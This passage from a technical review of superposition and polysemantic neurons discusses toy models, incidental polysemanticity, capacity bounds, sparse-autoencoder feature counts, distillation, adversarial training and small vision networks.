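This is good evidence that the network computes in superposition, although its outputs are approximate. For active features, they are only about 81% of the correct values, which reduces interference with the inactive ones. The limit on linear readouts still applies, so the network's mean squared error over all inputs can't be much lower than that of the obvious solution. The network has replaced large errors on half the features with smaller errors spread across all of them.

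*Neural networks learn Bloom filters* describes a similar solution to a different task. The network receives a weighted mixture of a few tokens and must assign equal probability to each of them and almost none to the rest. It learned to give each token its own set of neurons. A token gets a high probability if the input activates its whole set. Occasionally, the input tokens together activate the whole set of a token that is not in the input, which then also gets a high probability. The post explains much of this mechanism but not why the probabilities come out so nearly equal. The network is small and the task is artificial, as in the fourth-power experiment.

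### Capacity pressure on neurons and on stored activations

These results suggest that a network can run short of capacity to compute features well before it runs short of capacity to store them. Neurons that compute new features need enough weights to specify which features to compute, but storage doesn't have this requirement. In Adler and Shavit's setting, m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features, while m dimensions can store exponentially many if few are active at once. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of networks trained on pairwise ANDs, concludes that models probably face strong pressure to compress computation into as few neurons as possible.

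If every neuron must be monosemantic, this limit falls further, to m features. The residual stream has no neurons, so the requirement doesn't directly limit how many features it can store.

A network with fewer neurons than features may still drop some features instead of computing them with shared neurons, depending on the loss and the readout. The network with 50 neurons dropped half its features when trained with squared error but shared its neurons when trained with higher powers of the error. The absolute-value network shared neurons even with squared error, probably because the ReLU on its output could remove some of the interference.

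## Can neurons be polysemantic when there is room for every feature?

A layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also form in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding them does not prove that the layer is short of dimensions. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) demonstrated this in small trained models and called it incidental polysemanticity. Before training, the random starting weights determine which neuron responds most strongly to each feature. Two unrelated features sometimes share that neuron, and training can then reinforce the overlap instead of removing it.

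### A model with enough neurons

The preliminary report of this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a variant of the basic toy model with n features and m hidden units, where m is at least n. The output is x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx), without biases. Each training input has exactly one active feature, with a value of 1. The loss also includes an L1 penalty equal to λ times the sum of the hidden layer's absolute activations.

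When only feature i is active, the hidden vector is w_i, so the total loss is

L = Σ_i [ (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i · w_j)² + λ Σ_k |W_ki| ]

where W_ki is the weight from feature i to hidden unit k. The first two terms are the one-active loss from the basic model, with equal importance and zero biases. They don't change if the hidden space rotates, but the L1 penalty does. A direction of length 1 has a penalty of λ if it lies along one unit's axis and λ√m if it is spread evenly over all m units. This makes the axes special, so the hidden units can stand in for neurons even though they have no nonlinearity.

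The model reconstructs every input perfectly if all directions have length 1 and no two have a positive inner product. Each feature can have its own neuron, or two features can share a neuron as an antipodal pair, which causes no errors here because the two are never active together. The L1 penalty is the same in both arrangements, so the loss does not favour monosemantic neurons.

### How two features end up on one neuron

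Each direction starts with small random weights on all m neurons. Ignoring interference and constant factors, a weight changes during training at the rate

d|W_ki|/dt = (1 − |w_i|²) |W_ki| − λ

The first term, which pushes w_i towards length 1, is proportional to the weight's current size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Weights above λ/(1 − |w_i|²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. As weights reach zero, the length of w_i gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises, which eliminates larger weights too. Eventually only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start, even if it was only slightly larger than the others.

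Two features collide if their largest starting weights are on the same neuron. For any given pair, the chance of this is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). The outcome depends on the signs of the two weights:

- If the signs are the same, the two directions have a positive inner product and the features interfere. This quickly shrinks one or both weights to zero, so at least one feature moves to another neuron.
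- If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and nothing pushes the features apart. The neuron ends up representing both.

The signs are opposite half the time, which gives about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

Experiments tested this in models with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons at m = 256, 16 at m = 1,024 and 4 at m = 4,096. All the trained weights were close to 0, 1 or −1, so the neurons were not polysemantic merely because orthogonal directions had rotated away from the axes.

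Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to reduce polysemanticity. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the expected number of polysemantic ones, and with 256 features, it takes more than 16,384 neurons to bring that expected number below one. Similarly, in the birthday problem, two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days.

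With 256 features and 256 neurons, 64 shared neurons would leave 128 neurons with one feature each and 64 with none. The capacities would then add up to 192, the number of neurons in use. In Ivanov and colleagues' models, where features outnumbered dimensions, they added up to about m.

### Features that are sometimes active together

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on features never being active together. The commenter expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were active independently and often enough. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect of co-occurrence needed measuring.

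Because features sometimes co-occur, the loss is lower when they have separate neurons, but only slightly if the features are rare. At p = 0.01, the antipodal pair's expected squared error of 2p² is only 0.0002. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* likewise argues that, for sparse features in general, the incentive to align features with neurons can be so weak that regularization or gradient noise outweighs it.

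The L1 penalty can even keep a pair together when separating it would lower the loss. Suppose training has already put two features on one neuron and another neuron is unused. Giving one of the features a small weight δ on the unused neuron reduces the reconstruction error by at most order δ², but increases the penalty by order δ. For small enough δ the total loss rises, so gradient descent does not take that step. Without the penalty, moving both features slightly towards the unused neuron lowers the loss if they are sometimes active together, and training can eventually separate them. This calculation applies only to pairs that have already formed. Co-occurrence could still prevent some pairs from forming, and the experiments did not test that.

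The model's designers acknowledged that it also relies on regularization that is uncommon in modern networks. They suggested looking for the same winner-take-all process with other causes, such as activation functions or layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations. Lecomte and colleagues showed that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity. This is probably partly because noise encourages sparse activations, since a ReLU neuron whose input is far below zero stays off and passes no noise on. The starting point can also matter in other ways. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that a negative initial bias produced about as many monosemantic neurons as the best L1 penalty, at a lower loss.

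### Mistaking unfinished training for superposition

Feature directions can also overlap because training stopped too early. The 2026 replication *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports this in its control models, which had 20 features and 20 dimensions. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition at p = 0.05, and about 82% at p = 0.01.

Every feature had its own dimension only after Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, who carried out the replication, trained these sparse models again for 8,000 steps. The models already had enough dimensions but needed more training, because a rare feature appears in few training examples and the model seldom gets a gradient that improves that feature's direction.

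The numbers roughly fit this explanation. If the batches are the same size, a feature with p = 0.01 is active about as often in 8,000 steps as one with p = 0.05 is in 1,600. At p = 0.05, all but 8% of the features were already separated after 1,500 steps.

Negative overlap probably takes longest to remove, because it causes errors only when both features are active. At p = 0.01, a given pair is active together on one input in 10,000. The remaining errors are so rare that the average loss is a poor guide to whether training has finished.

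Using several seeds did not prevent the mistake, because every run was limited to 1,500 steps. The control with as many dimensions as features exposed the problem, because its correct answer was known in advance. Similar errors could easily go unnoticed in a model with fewer dimensions than features, where some superposition is expected.

### Telling the causes apart

A neuron that appears polysemantic may not be, which is worth checking before looking for a cause. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a confound in language models, where the inputs that activate a neuron may express different concepts but share a word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may simply detect the word. Apparent single meanings can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns in the inputs that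 most strongly activated random directions about as often as in those for trained neurons.

If a neuron does represent several unrelated features, four tests can help to explain why. In the toy models, the three causes should give these results:

| Test | Too few dimensions | Chance collisions | Too little training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the layer | Sharing ends once there is room for every feature | Number of shared neurons falls only as 1/m | Overlap can persist even with room for every feature |
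| Train for longer | Sharing remains | Sharing remains, at least with an L1 penalty | Overlap disappears |
| Change the random seed | Similar amount of sharing, mostly among less important features | Different pairs share | Overlap recurs if training is equally short |
| Count the recoverable features | Can exceed m | At most m | At most m |

Widening a layer can reduce polysemanticity whether the cause is a shortage of dimensions or collisions that occur even when there is room for every feature. Polysemanticity should disappear when the layer's width m reaches the number of features n if the cause is a shortage, but decline gradually far beyond that point if the cause is collisions. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic classification experiment in which the learned directions became orthogonal once there were as many dimensions as classes, as expected from a shortage. In a real network,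 however, nobody knows n, and a wider network may represent features that a narrower one drops. If polysemantic neurons persist in the wider network, it may still be short of dimensions.

With 256 neurons, the probability that two particular features land on the same neuron with opposite signs is about 1 in 512. If the same two features share a neuron in run after run with different random seeds, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Pairings that change between runs do not prove that the sharing is incidental, because equally important features can also pair up differently in each run when there are too few dimensions.

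Finding more than m recoverable features is the most direct evidence that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, but it does not show that the features compete for space. The number of recoverable features can exceed m when features are correlated, as in the earlier example with December and January, so the correlations between features also need to be measured.

Counting features is also difficult when they are unknown. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct each activation vector from a few of them. But *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that standard quality measures for these dictionaries were broadly similar for trained and randomly initialized transformers. A dictionary with more than m interpretable entries is therefore weak evidence that training put more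 than m features into the layer. A random network is a useful control, and the count should include only features whose values a decoder can recover accurately.

Further evidence could come from an intervention proposed in *Incidental polysemanticity*, which duplicates a polysemantic neuron, halves the outgoing weights of both copies, adds a little noise to their incoming weights and trains for a few more steps. If the sharing was accidental, each copy might take over one of the two features. In the toy model, the L1 penalty should push each feature onto one copy. If the noise determines which copy independently for each feature, about half the pairs would separate on the first attempt. The paper does not report testing this. Separating the features would not rule out a shortage of neurons, since duplication adds one.

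The same report raises the question of whether most polysemanticity in real networks is incidental or necessary, and whether the final weights alone are enough to tell. Lawrence Chan wrote in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of polysemanticity, but he had no concrete demonstration of the other causes in real models. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

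## Do the same drivers operate in trained networks?

Nobody can directly observe how many features a trained network has, how often each is active or how much each matters. Studies of trained networks therefore use stand-ins for features, such as tokens, entries in a learned dictionary or the channels of a vision network. So far, these studies provide more evidence about width than about sparsity or importance.

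### Tokens as features

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* uses tokens, which are words or pieces of words, as features to test a prediction about how a language model's loss falls with width. The model's last matrix, the language-model head, has a row of m numbers for each token, where m is the width. The model scores possible next tokens by taking the inner product of its final hidden state with each row. A typical vocabulary has more than fifty thousand tokens, while the width is at most a few thousand, so the rows must overlap. Token frequencies are also easy to count.

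The prediction comes from a toy model in which weight decay controlled the amount of superposition while the data stayed the same. Positive weight decay shrinks all the feature vectors during training, and the rarer features drop out. Negative weight decay pushes every vector's length towards 1, which keeps all the features represented. The largest models had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions.

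With little superposition, most of the loss comes from dropped features and is proportional to their total frequency, so how fast the loss falls with width depends on the data. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α > 1, and the model keeps the m most frequent features, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1).

When every feature is represented, the loss comes from interference instead. It then falls roughly as 1/m, as Guo and colleagues also found, because the average squared overlap between feature vectors falls at about that rate. For three very different frequency distributions, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, close to the predicted 1. The rule failed only for steep distributions, with α above about 1.5.

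The researchers then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No token had a row of length zero, so none had been dropped. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, but the data were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, within the range where the toy model predicts a 1/m loss. To test this, they fitted the models' losses on four collections of text with

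L = C/m^a + L_0

The fit had 18 parameters, 16 of which were values of the constant L_0, one for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent derived from published results for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind had trained to study scaling, was 0.88 ± 0.06.

These exponents are close to 1, but they do not show that interference causes the loss to fall:

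- Wider models are usually deeper as well. The researchers themselves expect depth to contribute to the loss, and they get an exponent near 1 only by assuming that its contribution falls at a similar rate.
- An earlier model of scaling also predicts a 1/m loss, but attributes it to averaging over many noisy parameters that do the same job.
- Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so this pattern in the head does not show that training arranged the rows to reduce interference.

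Shi and colleagues add that the measurements cover only the head, not the intermediate layers. A fitted exponent near 1 is also compatible with many levels of sparsity. In the toy model, changing the average number of active features changed the size of the loss but not the exponent, and the exponent was about the same for many frequency distributions.

Weight decay suppressed superposition in the toy model, but language models represent all their tokens without any pressure to lengthen the vectors. The researchers suggest that the loss function used for predicting tokens may explain the difference, but they did not test this.

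### Dictionary entries as features

Researchers usually use the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary as stand-ins for a network's internal features. Sarkar and Deka (2026) used such dictionaries in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* to predict how much a language model loses when it is made narrower. This is the closest test so far of width, sparsity and importance together.

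In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Sarkar and Deka assume that a student represents as many of the teacher's features as its width allows, starting with the most important, and that the rest contribute to its loss in proportion to their importance. Their teacher was Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 entries on three of its layers and measured each entry's importance by its average squared activation.

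In layer 12, 28,665 entries were in use, and about 218 were active at a time. The E ln(n/E) formula for the critical width then gives 1,065 dimensions. Sarkar and Deka trained five students with the same depth as the teacher:

| Student width | Entries the theory drops | Predicted loss (importance units) | Measured loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
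| 512 | 14,881 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The measured losses rank in the predicted order. Multiplying the predictions by 8.97 and adding 0.623 reproduces the measured losses with an R² of 0.993. The added constant represents loss that does not depend on width.

This is weaker support than the R² suggests. The students ranged from 18 million to 405 million parameters, so almost any theory would predict that the narrow ones do worse. The fit also has two adjustable constants and only five data points. Sarkar and Deka fitted a second formula, 11.6/m^0.47 + 0.13, with an even higher R² of 0.998. At a width of 1,024, the width-dependent term in this formula accounts for about three quarters of the loss, whereas the first fit attributes less than 1% to limited width.

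The critical width also depends on the dictionary, since the number of entries in use cannot exceed the dictionary size the researchers chose. Ten times as many entries, with the same number active, would raise the critical width to about 1,570. In toy models with known features, the theory ranked the losses well, with a correlation of 0.93, but tended to overestimate them, with a mean absolute error of 94% of the true value.

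To see what the students had lost, Sarkar and Deka trained linear probes for six broad properties of a text. Even the narrowest student kept nearly all of this information. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.9% for recognising French and from 96.5% to 94.1% for texts about sports. They conclude that the loss comes from thousands of minor features, but they did not check which dictionary entries survived, so they assumed rather than tested that the least important features are lost first.

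### Counting effective features

Simply counting dictionary entries treats one that is hardly ever active the same as one in constant use. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight the entries by their activity instead. If p_i is entry i's share of the total activation over many inputs, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

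F, the effective number of features, is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four equally active entries give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. They interpret a value above 1 as lossy compression, because the layer then has too few neurons to give each effective feature its own.

F measures how evenly activity is spread over the dictionary, not the angles between directions, so a change in F does not show whether features overlap more or less. Rare features also add little to F, even if they matter a great deal when active.

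Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons. The values from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with those computed directly from the models' weights. On another small task, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, but only if the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty, larger dictionaries kept splitting features into more entries. The researchers therefore recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way, not as a literal count.

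They also applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a small language model. About 21,000 dictionary entries were active in one early MLP layer. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but a figure gives about 10,000, or 20 per neuron. Both numbers suggest strong compression, but they don't show what caused it.

One small experiment comes closer to testing the causes. Bereska and colleagues trained transformers to reverse or sort short sequences, tasks in which most features are probably active on most inputs. When they reduced the width, effective features per neuron rose to about 1 and no further, and then performance collapsed. The toy models predict this for features that are not sparse, although the experiment did not vary sparsity itself.

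The second experiment used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, and narrow networks lost the most. A likely reason is that each feature needs backup copies on several neurons, which leaves less room for other features.

### Scarcity and abundance under adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network fail. Superposition may make such attacks easier, because an attacker can activate many overlapping features whose interference adds up in one direction. In toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They predicted that training a network on adversarial examples, known as adversarial training, would reduce superposition.

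Bereska and colleagues tested this in fully connected and convolutional networks that classified images from three standard datasets. They varied the difficulty of the task through the dataset and the number of classes, from 2 to 10, and varied capacity through the width. They then compared the number of effective features at several strengths of adversarial training. The result depended on both difficulty and capacity:

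- With two classes, the number of effective features usually rose, up to double its original value. With ten classes, it often fell, by up to 60%.
- In networks with a single hidden layer, those with 8 neurons lost effective features on every task. Those with 512 neurons gained them, even with ten classes.
- In ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, widening the layers strongly increased the gain. At a quarter of the normal width, adversarial training hardly changed the overall number.

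Adversarial training reduces the number of effective features when the task is hard relative to the network's capacity, which the researchers call the scarcity regime. It increases the number when the network has spare capacity, which they call the abundance regime.

This pattern would be expected if features compete for limited capacity. Adversarial training makes interference more harmful, because attackers look for inputs on which it adds up. A network with little spare capacity can reduce interference by dropping some features and giving the others more space, while a network with more capacity can keep its existing features and add ones that help it resist attacks.

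The experiments do not establish this mechanism, since nobody checked which features disappeared or whether the remaining ones overlapped less. Some results also remain unexplained. In some networks, mild adversarial training increased the number of effective features, while stronger training reduced it below the original number. Fully connected networks sometimes had fewer effective features with two classes than with three.

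In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Thirty of the features had active values up to 6, and the other 70 had active values up to 0.2. At every sparsity tested, adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training dropped none at p = 0.12 and p = 0.1.

The weak features stood for patterns that are easy to disrupt, but they were also much less important. Their values were 30 times smaller, so dropping one added 900 times less to the squared error. At p = 0.1, an attack could change the input by a total of about 0.9, more than four times the largest value of a weak feature, so it is not surprising that the model dropped them. Elimadi has not yet tested the explanation in real networks.

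Other evidence from trained networks depends on the proxy used to measure superposition. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gorton and Lewis, who used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. In ResNet-18, more robust models had lower error, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. But a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct one network's activations better than another's for other reasons.

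Shi and colleagues also describe experiments in which Stevinson and colleagues used image classes as features. In vision transformers, narrowing a bottleneck layer made successful attacks correlate more strongly with interference between classes. In the synthetic classification experiment mentioned earlier, all 1,000 attacks failed once there were as many dimensions as classes.

### Interference in small vision networks

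Capacity should be especially scarce in very small networks. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers, focusing on those with under 1.5 million parameters. They used the output of each channel as a proxy for a feature. They measured overlap between channels directly and tried to suppress interference to test how much each network relied on it.

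To suppress interference, they added SoLU, an activation function first designed to make neurons in language models easier to interpret. It amplifies strong activations relative to weak ones. They placed several types of building block in the same overall network and compared accuracy with and without SoLU on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes:

| Type of block | Normalisation | Loss of accuracy with SoLU |
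|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck (MobileNetV2 and V3) | Batch | about 50% |
| Inverted bottleneck | Layer | 17% |
| Sandglass (MobileNeXt) | Batch | 42% |
| Sandglass | Layer | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | Batch | 6% |
| ConvNeXt | Layer | about 1% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that some designs perform poorly at very small sizes because they depend on interference. They built a new block that combined elements of the least affected designs. On ImageNet, a much larger set of images, it performed about as well as MobileNetV1 at the smallest sizes and better than MobileNetV2 and V3 at larger ones.

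The evidence that interference explains these differences is weak. The added module contains layer normalisation as well as SoLU, which may partly explain why networks with batch normalisation lost the most accuracy. The measured overlaps do not match the losses in accuracy either. Channels were mostly close to orthogonal in both MobileNetV3, which lost the most accuracy, and ConvNeXt, which lost the least. Overlap between the outputs of two channels also differs from overlap between the directions of two features, since one feature can drive several channels.

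The results suggest that a small network's design affects how well it tolerates having weak activations suppressed. They do not show whether rare or unimportant features share dimensions first, because Hollard and colleagues did not measure how frequent or important the features were.

### Do rarer features overlap more?

The toy models predict that frequent and important features in language models should have less interference than rare and unimportant ones. Few studies have tested this, and none of the studies described here sorts a language model's features by frequency or importance and compares their overlaps. Guo and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to test their predictions in language models, but leave this for later work.

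*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* measures both token frequencies and token overlaps, the two quantities needed here, but reports them separately. In its toy models, the most frequent features had smaller overlaps and longer vectors, whereas in Guo and colleagues' models the most frequent features had shorter vectors. The difference may come from the negative weight decay, and it makes the length of a token's row a poor substitute for measuring its overlaps.

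The closest evidence from real data comes from the small autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained on words from Wikipedia. It is still a toy model, but its word frequencies and correlations are real. With 800 dimensions, the model stored the 522 most frequent words in a form of superposition that a linear decoder could read. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to filter out interference.

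Frequent words were therefore easier to read, but they could still overlap rather than each having its own dimension. Constructive interference between correlated words kept them readable. Correlations also affected which words separated first as the model grew wider. At one width, the months were already orthogonal, while Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern.

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these models represent relationships between features through overlap, rather than keeping important features orthogonal. Its evidence comes from a fairly small set of features with available human ratings of meaning. If the paper is right, two important features may overlap because their meanings are related, even when the model has room to separate them.

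An experiment with a two-billion-parameter language model also suggests that some overlap is unnecessary. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports that the model's dictionary directions did not become close to orthogonal without a penalty on overlap, but moved closer to orthogonal as the penalty increased. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not change significantly. The model may still have lost features that these problems do not require, so the result does not show that reducing overlap is harmless.

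Elhage and colleagues also expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, because these models activate only some of their neurons for each input and so can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Shi and colleagues looked for a direct test of this prediction and found none.

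## Must monosemantic neurons raise compression elsewhere?

Suppose a task has n useful features, a layer has m < n neurons, and some or all of those neurons must each respond to only one feature. The network must then pack the other features more tightly somewhere else if it keeps every feature, gains no neurons and moves nothing to another layer, and if the features that now get their own neurons were sharing dimensions before. If any of these conditions fails, compression need not rise anywhere.

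### What the capacity bound implies

Reserve r of the m neurons for one feature each, with r smaller than m. No other feature can have any weight on a reserved neuron, so the directions of the remaining n − r features all lie in the space of the other m − r neurons. The capacity bound applies to that smaller space too, and the capacities of these features therefore add up to at most m − r. If the network keeps all of them, their average capacity is at most

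(m − r) / (n − r)

Suppose a layer represents n features in m dimensions, where n is larger than m, and reserves r neurons (at least one) for a single feature each. The other n − r features share the remaining m − r dimensions, so the number of features per dimension in the unreserved part rises from n/m to (n − r)/(m − r). It stays at n/m for the layer as a whole, which still represents n features in m dimensions.

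The bound also holds when a reserved feature has some weight on the other neurons, because that weight adds interference there and can only lower the capacities of the remaining features. It holds too when two reserved neurons respond to the same feature, because more features must then share the same space.

Whether the remaining features lose anything depends on how much capacity the reserved ones had to begin with. If the layer was already using all its capacity, the remaining features lose at least

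r − (the sum of the reserved features' earlier capacities)

This is zero if every reserved feature already had a dedicated dimension. The network then only has to line those dimensions up with neurons.

If every neuron must be monosemantic, r equals m and the layer has no space left for the other n − m features.

### Ten features in five dimensions

The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues shows what this costs. Take ten features with coefficient 1, five neurons and a kurtosis of 9, which corresponds to features that are active on 20% of inputs if their active values are evenly spread. The figures below are calculations from the model's loss formula, not results of training:

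| Monosemantic neurons | Capacity of each other feature | Other features per other neuron | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 1/2 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 2.25 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 3.5 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 6 | 26.7 |
| All 5 | 0 (five features dropped) | – | 40 |

The claim holds with three reserved neurons. Giving three features their own neurons eliminates their loss of 4.8, but the loss from the other seven features rises from 11.2 to 21.5.

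With five reserved neurons, the layer represents five features exactly and drops the other five, so its compression falls from 2 to 1, the opposite of the claimed effect, and its loss rises to 40. Making the last neuron monosemantic raises the loss the most because that neuron was representing six features, and five of them are now dropped. With ten neurons, every feature could have its own and the loss would be 0.

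How much requiring monosemantic neurons raises the loss depends heavily on sparsity. At a kurtosis of 2, where features are active on 90% of inputs, sharing the five dimensions equally gives a loss of 6.7, whereas representing five features and dropping the rest gives 5. The best network therefore already drops five features, so requiring monosemantic neurons doesn't increase its loss. At a kurtosis of 3, both arrangements give a loss of 10. When the kurtosis κ is above 3, the loss with only monosemantic neurons is (κ + 1)/4 times the lowest possible loss. This ratio is 2.5 at κ = 9 and 11.5 at κ = 45, where features are active on 4% of inputs.

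The requirement can also add no loss when some features are more important than others. Suppose that κ is 9 again but three of the ten features have a coefficient of 3. By the allocation formula, each of these three would have its own dimension even without the requirement, and the other seven would have 2/7 each. The loss is 21.5 whether or not three neurons are reserved. The requirement therefore doesn't cause the compression of the other seven features, although they are as compressed as in the third row of the table.

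### Other directions, other layers or the error

"Elsewhere" can mean other directions in the same layer, other layers, or the network's error.

**Other directions in the same layer.** The capacity bound gives a figure only for this meaning of "elsewhere". Even here, the network can avoid extra compression by dropping features. With three neurons reserved in the ten-feature example, dropping three of the other seven features leaves four on two neurons, which keeps the original ratio of two per neuron. But the loss is then 30.4, compared with 21.5 if all seven are kept. Tighter packing is therefore not logically necessary, but in this model it gives a lower loss than dropping features when features are sparse and some neurons are still free to share.

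**Other layers.** The capacity bound applies to each layer separately. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about their bounds on linear readouts, which extend to several layers only once someone specifies the joint representation and its width. In the example, a second layer with five unused neurons could compute the five missing squares and add them to the output, if a residual connection carried the inputs to it. All ten neurons would be monosemantic, the loss would be 0 and neither layer would be compressed. If the second layer already represented ten features of its own on five neurons, adding five more would raise its compression from 2 to 3. Compression in the second layer rises above one feature per neuron only if that layer has too few neurons for all its features.

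Superposition can also remain in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Suppose an MLP layer expands to ten monosemantic neurons but reads its input from a stream with only five dimensions. The stream still has to carry ten features. Each neuron receives interference from the stream and is monosemantic only if its nonlinearity filters that interference out. Compression in the stream rises only if the stream has to carry more features than before.

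Dropping features raises a network's loss without increasing compression anywhere. Elhage and colleagues found that an L1 penalty on the hidden activations easily removed superposition from their toy models, but at a higher loss. They interpret the penalty as removing features below some threshold of importance, especially features that don't line up with neurons. If lost features counted as compression, the claim that monosemantic neurons raise compression elsewhere would be true by definition.

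### Is a small reduction free?

Elhage and colleagues argue that a network should be able to give up a little superposition with almost no effect on performance, even if removing all of it would do serious harm. At the optimum, the loss has zero slope with respect to the amount of superposition, because otherwise slightly more or slightly less would be better. A small enough reduction should therefore barely change the loss. They suggest that an L1 penalty could achieve this without any change to the architecture.

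Near a smooth minimum, the task loss rises with the square of the distance from that minimum. A weak penalty against superposition therefore reduces superposition roughly in proportion to the penalty's strength, but raises the task loss by an amount roughly proportional to the square of that strength.

In the ten-feature example without reserved neurons, each direction has a squared length of 0.8, and interference accounts for 12.8 of the total loss of 16. Reducing the squared lengths to 0.76 removes about 10% of the interference and raises the total loss by only 1%, but removing half the interference in the same way raises it by 34%.

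However, shortening the directions does not change which features each neuron responds to, so the neurons are as polysemantic as before. One could instead shift capacity towards three chosen features. Raising their capacities from 0.5 to 0.55 by taking capacity from the other seven adds about 0.06 to the loss, roughly 1% of the increase from giving the three features dedicated dimensions. Raising them to 0.75, halfway to dedicated dimensions, adds about 1.45, or 26% of that increase. At both points the three features still share dimensions, and they have neurons to themselves only once their dimensions are fully dedicated, when the increase in loss is no longer small.

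The argument also assumes that the network can change its superposition gradually and that training has reached a minimum. In the basic toy model, the best arrangement can jump from an antipodal pair to one dedicated dimension and one dropped feature. Except where the two arrangements have equal loss, switching from the better one to the other raises the loss by a definite amount. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the slope of the loss may not be zero, and a small reduction in superposition could either raise or lower the loss. The argument also doesn't establish how wide the margin is in a real network.

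A larger change can sometimes make a network more monosemantic without raising the loss, because it moves the network to a different solution rather than a small step away from an optimum. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* reports this result in models whose training reached a different local minimum. It is possible only if an equally good, more monosemantic solution exists, as it does when neurons are polysemantic by chance.

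### Is the number of neurons the right budget?

Elhage and colleagues accept that removing superposition while keeping the number of neurons fixed would probably make a language model much worse. Such models store information about very rare things, including people with only a modest public presence. The researchers cite themselves as an example, guessing that they come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. But they argue that networks are really limited by how much computation they use, not by how many neurons they have.

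In an ordinary (dense) layer, adding neurons adds computation because the layer evaluates every neuron on every input. A mixture-of-experts layer can have more neurons without a matching increase in computation because a router selects only a few blocks of them, called experts, for each input. Neurons that deal with German, for example, don't need to run on French text.

The argument is clearest in an idealised network that pays only for neurons that are active. In the ten-feature example, one of the best arrangements without reserved neurons puts two features on each of the five neurons. If each feature is active 20% of the time, a shared neuron is active 36% of the time. The two ways of arranging the features then compare as follows:

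| Arrangement | Neurons evaluated per input in a dense layer | Neurons active per input, on average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five neurons with two features each | 5 | 1.8 | 16 |
| Ten neurons with one feature each | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Giving each feature its own neuron doubles the computation in a dense layer, but adds only 11% in the idealised network, where the loss falls to zero. The extra computation in the idealised network comes entirely from inputs on which both features of a pair are active, the same inputs on which the features would have interfered. When features are active only 4% of the time, the increase is about 2%.

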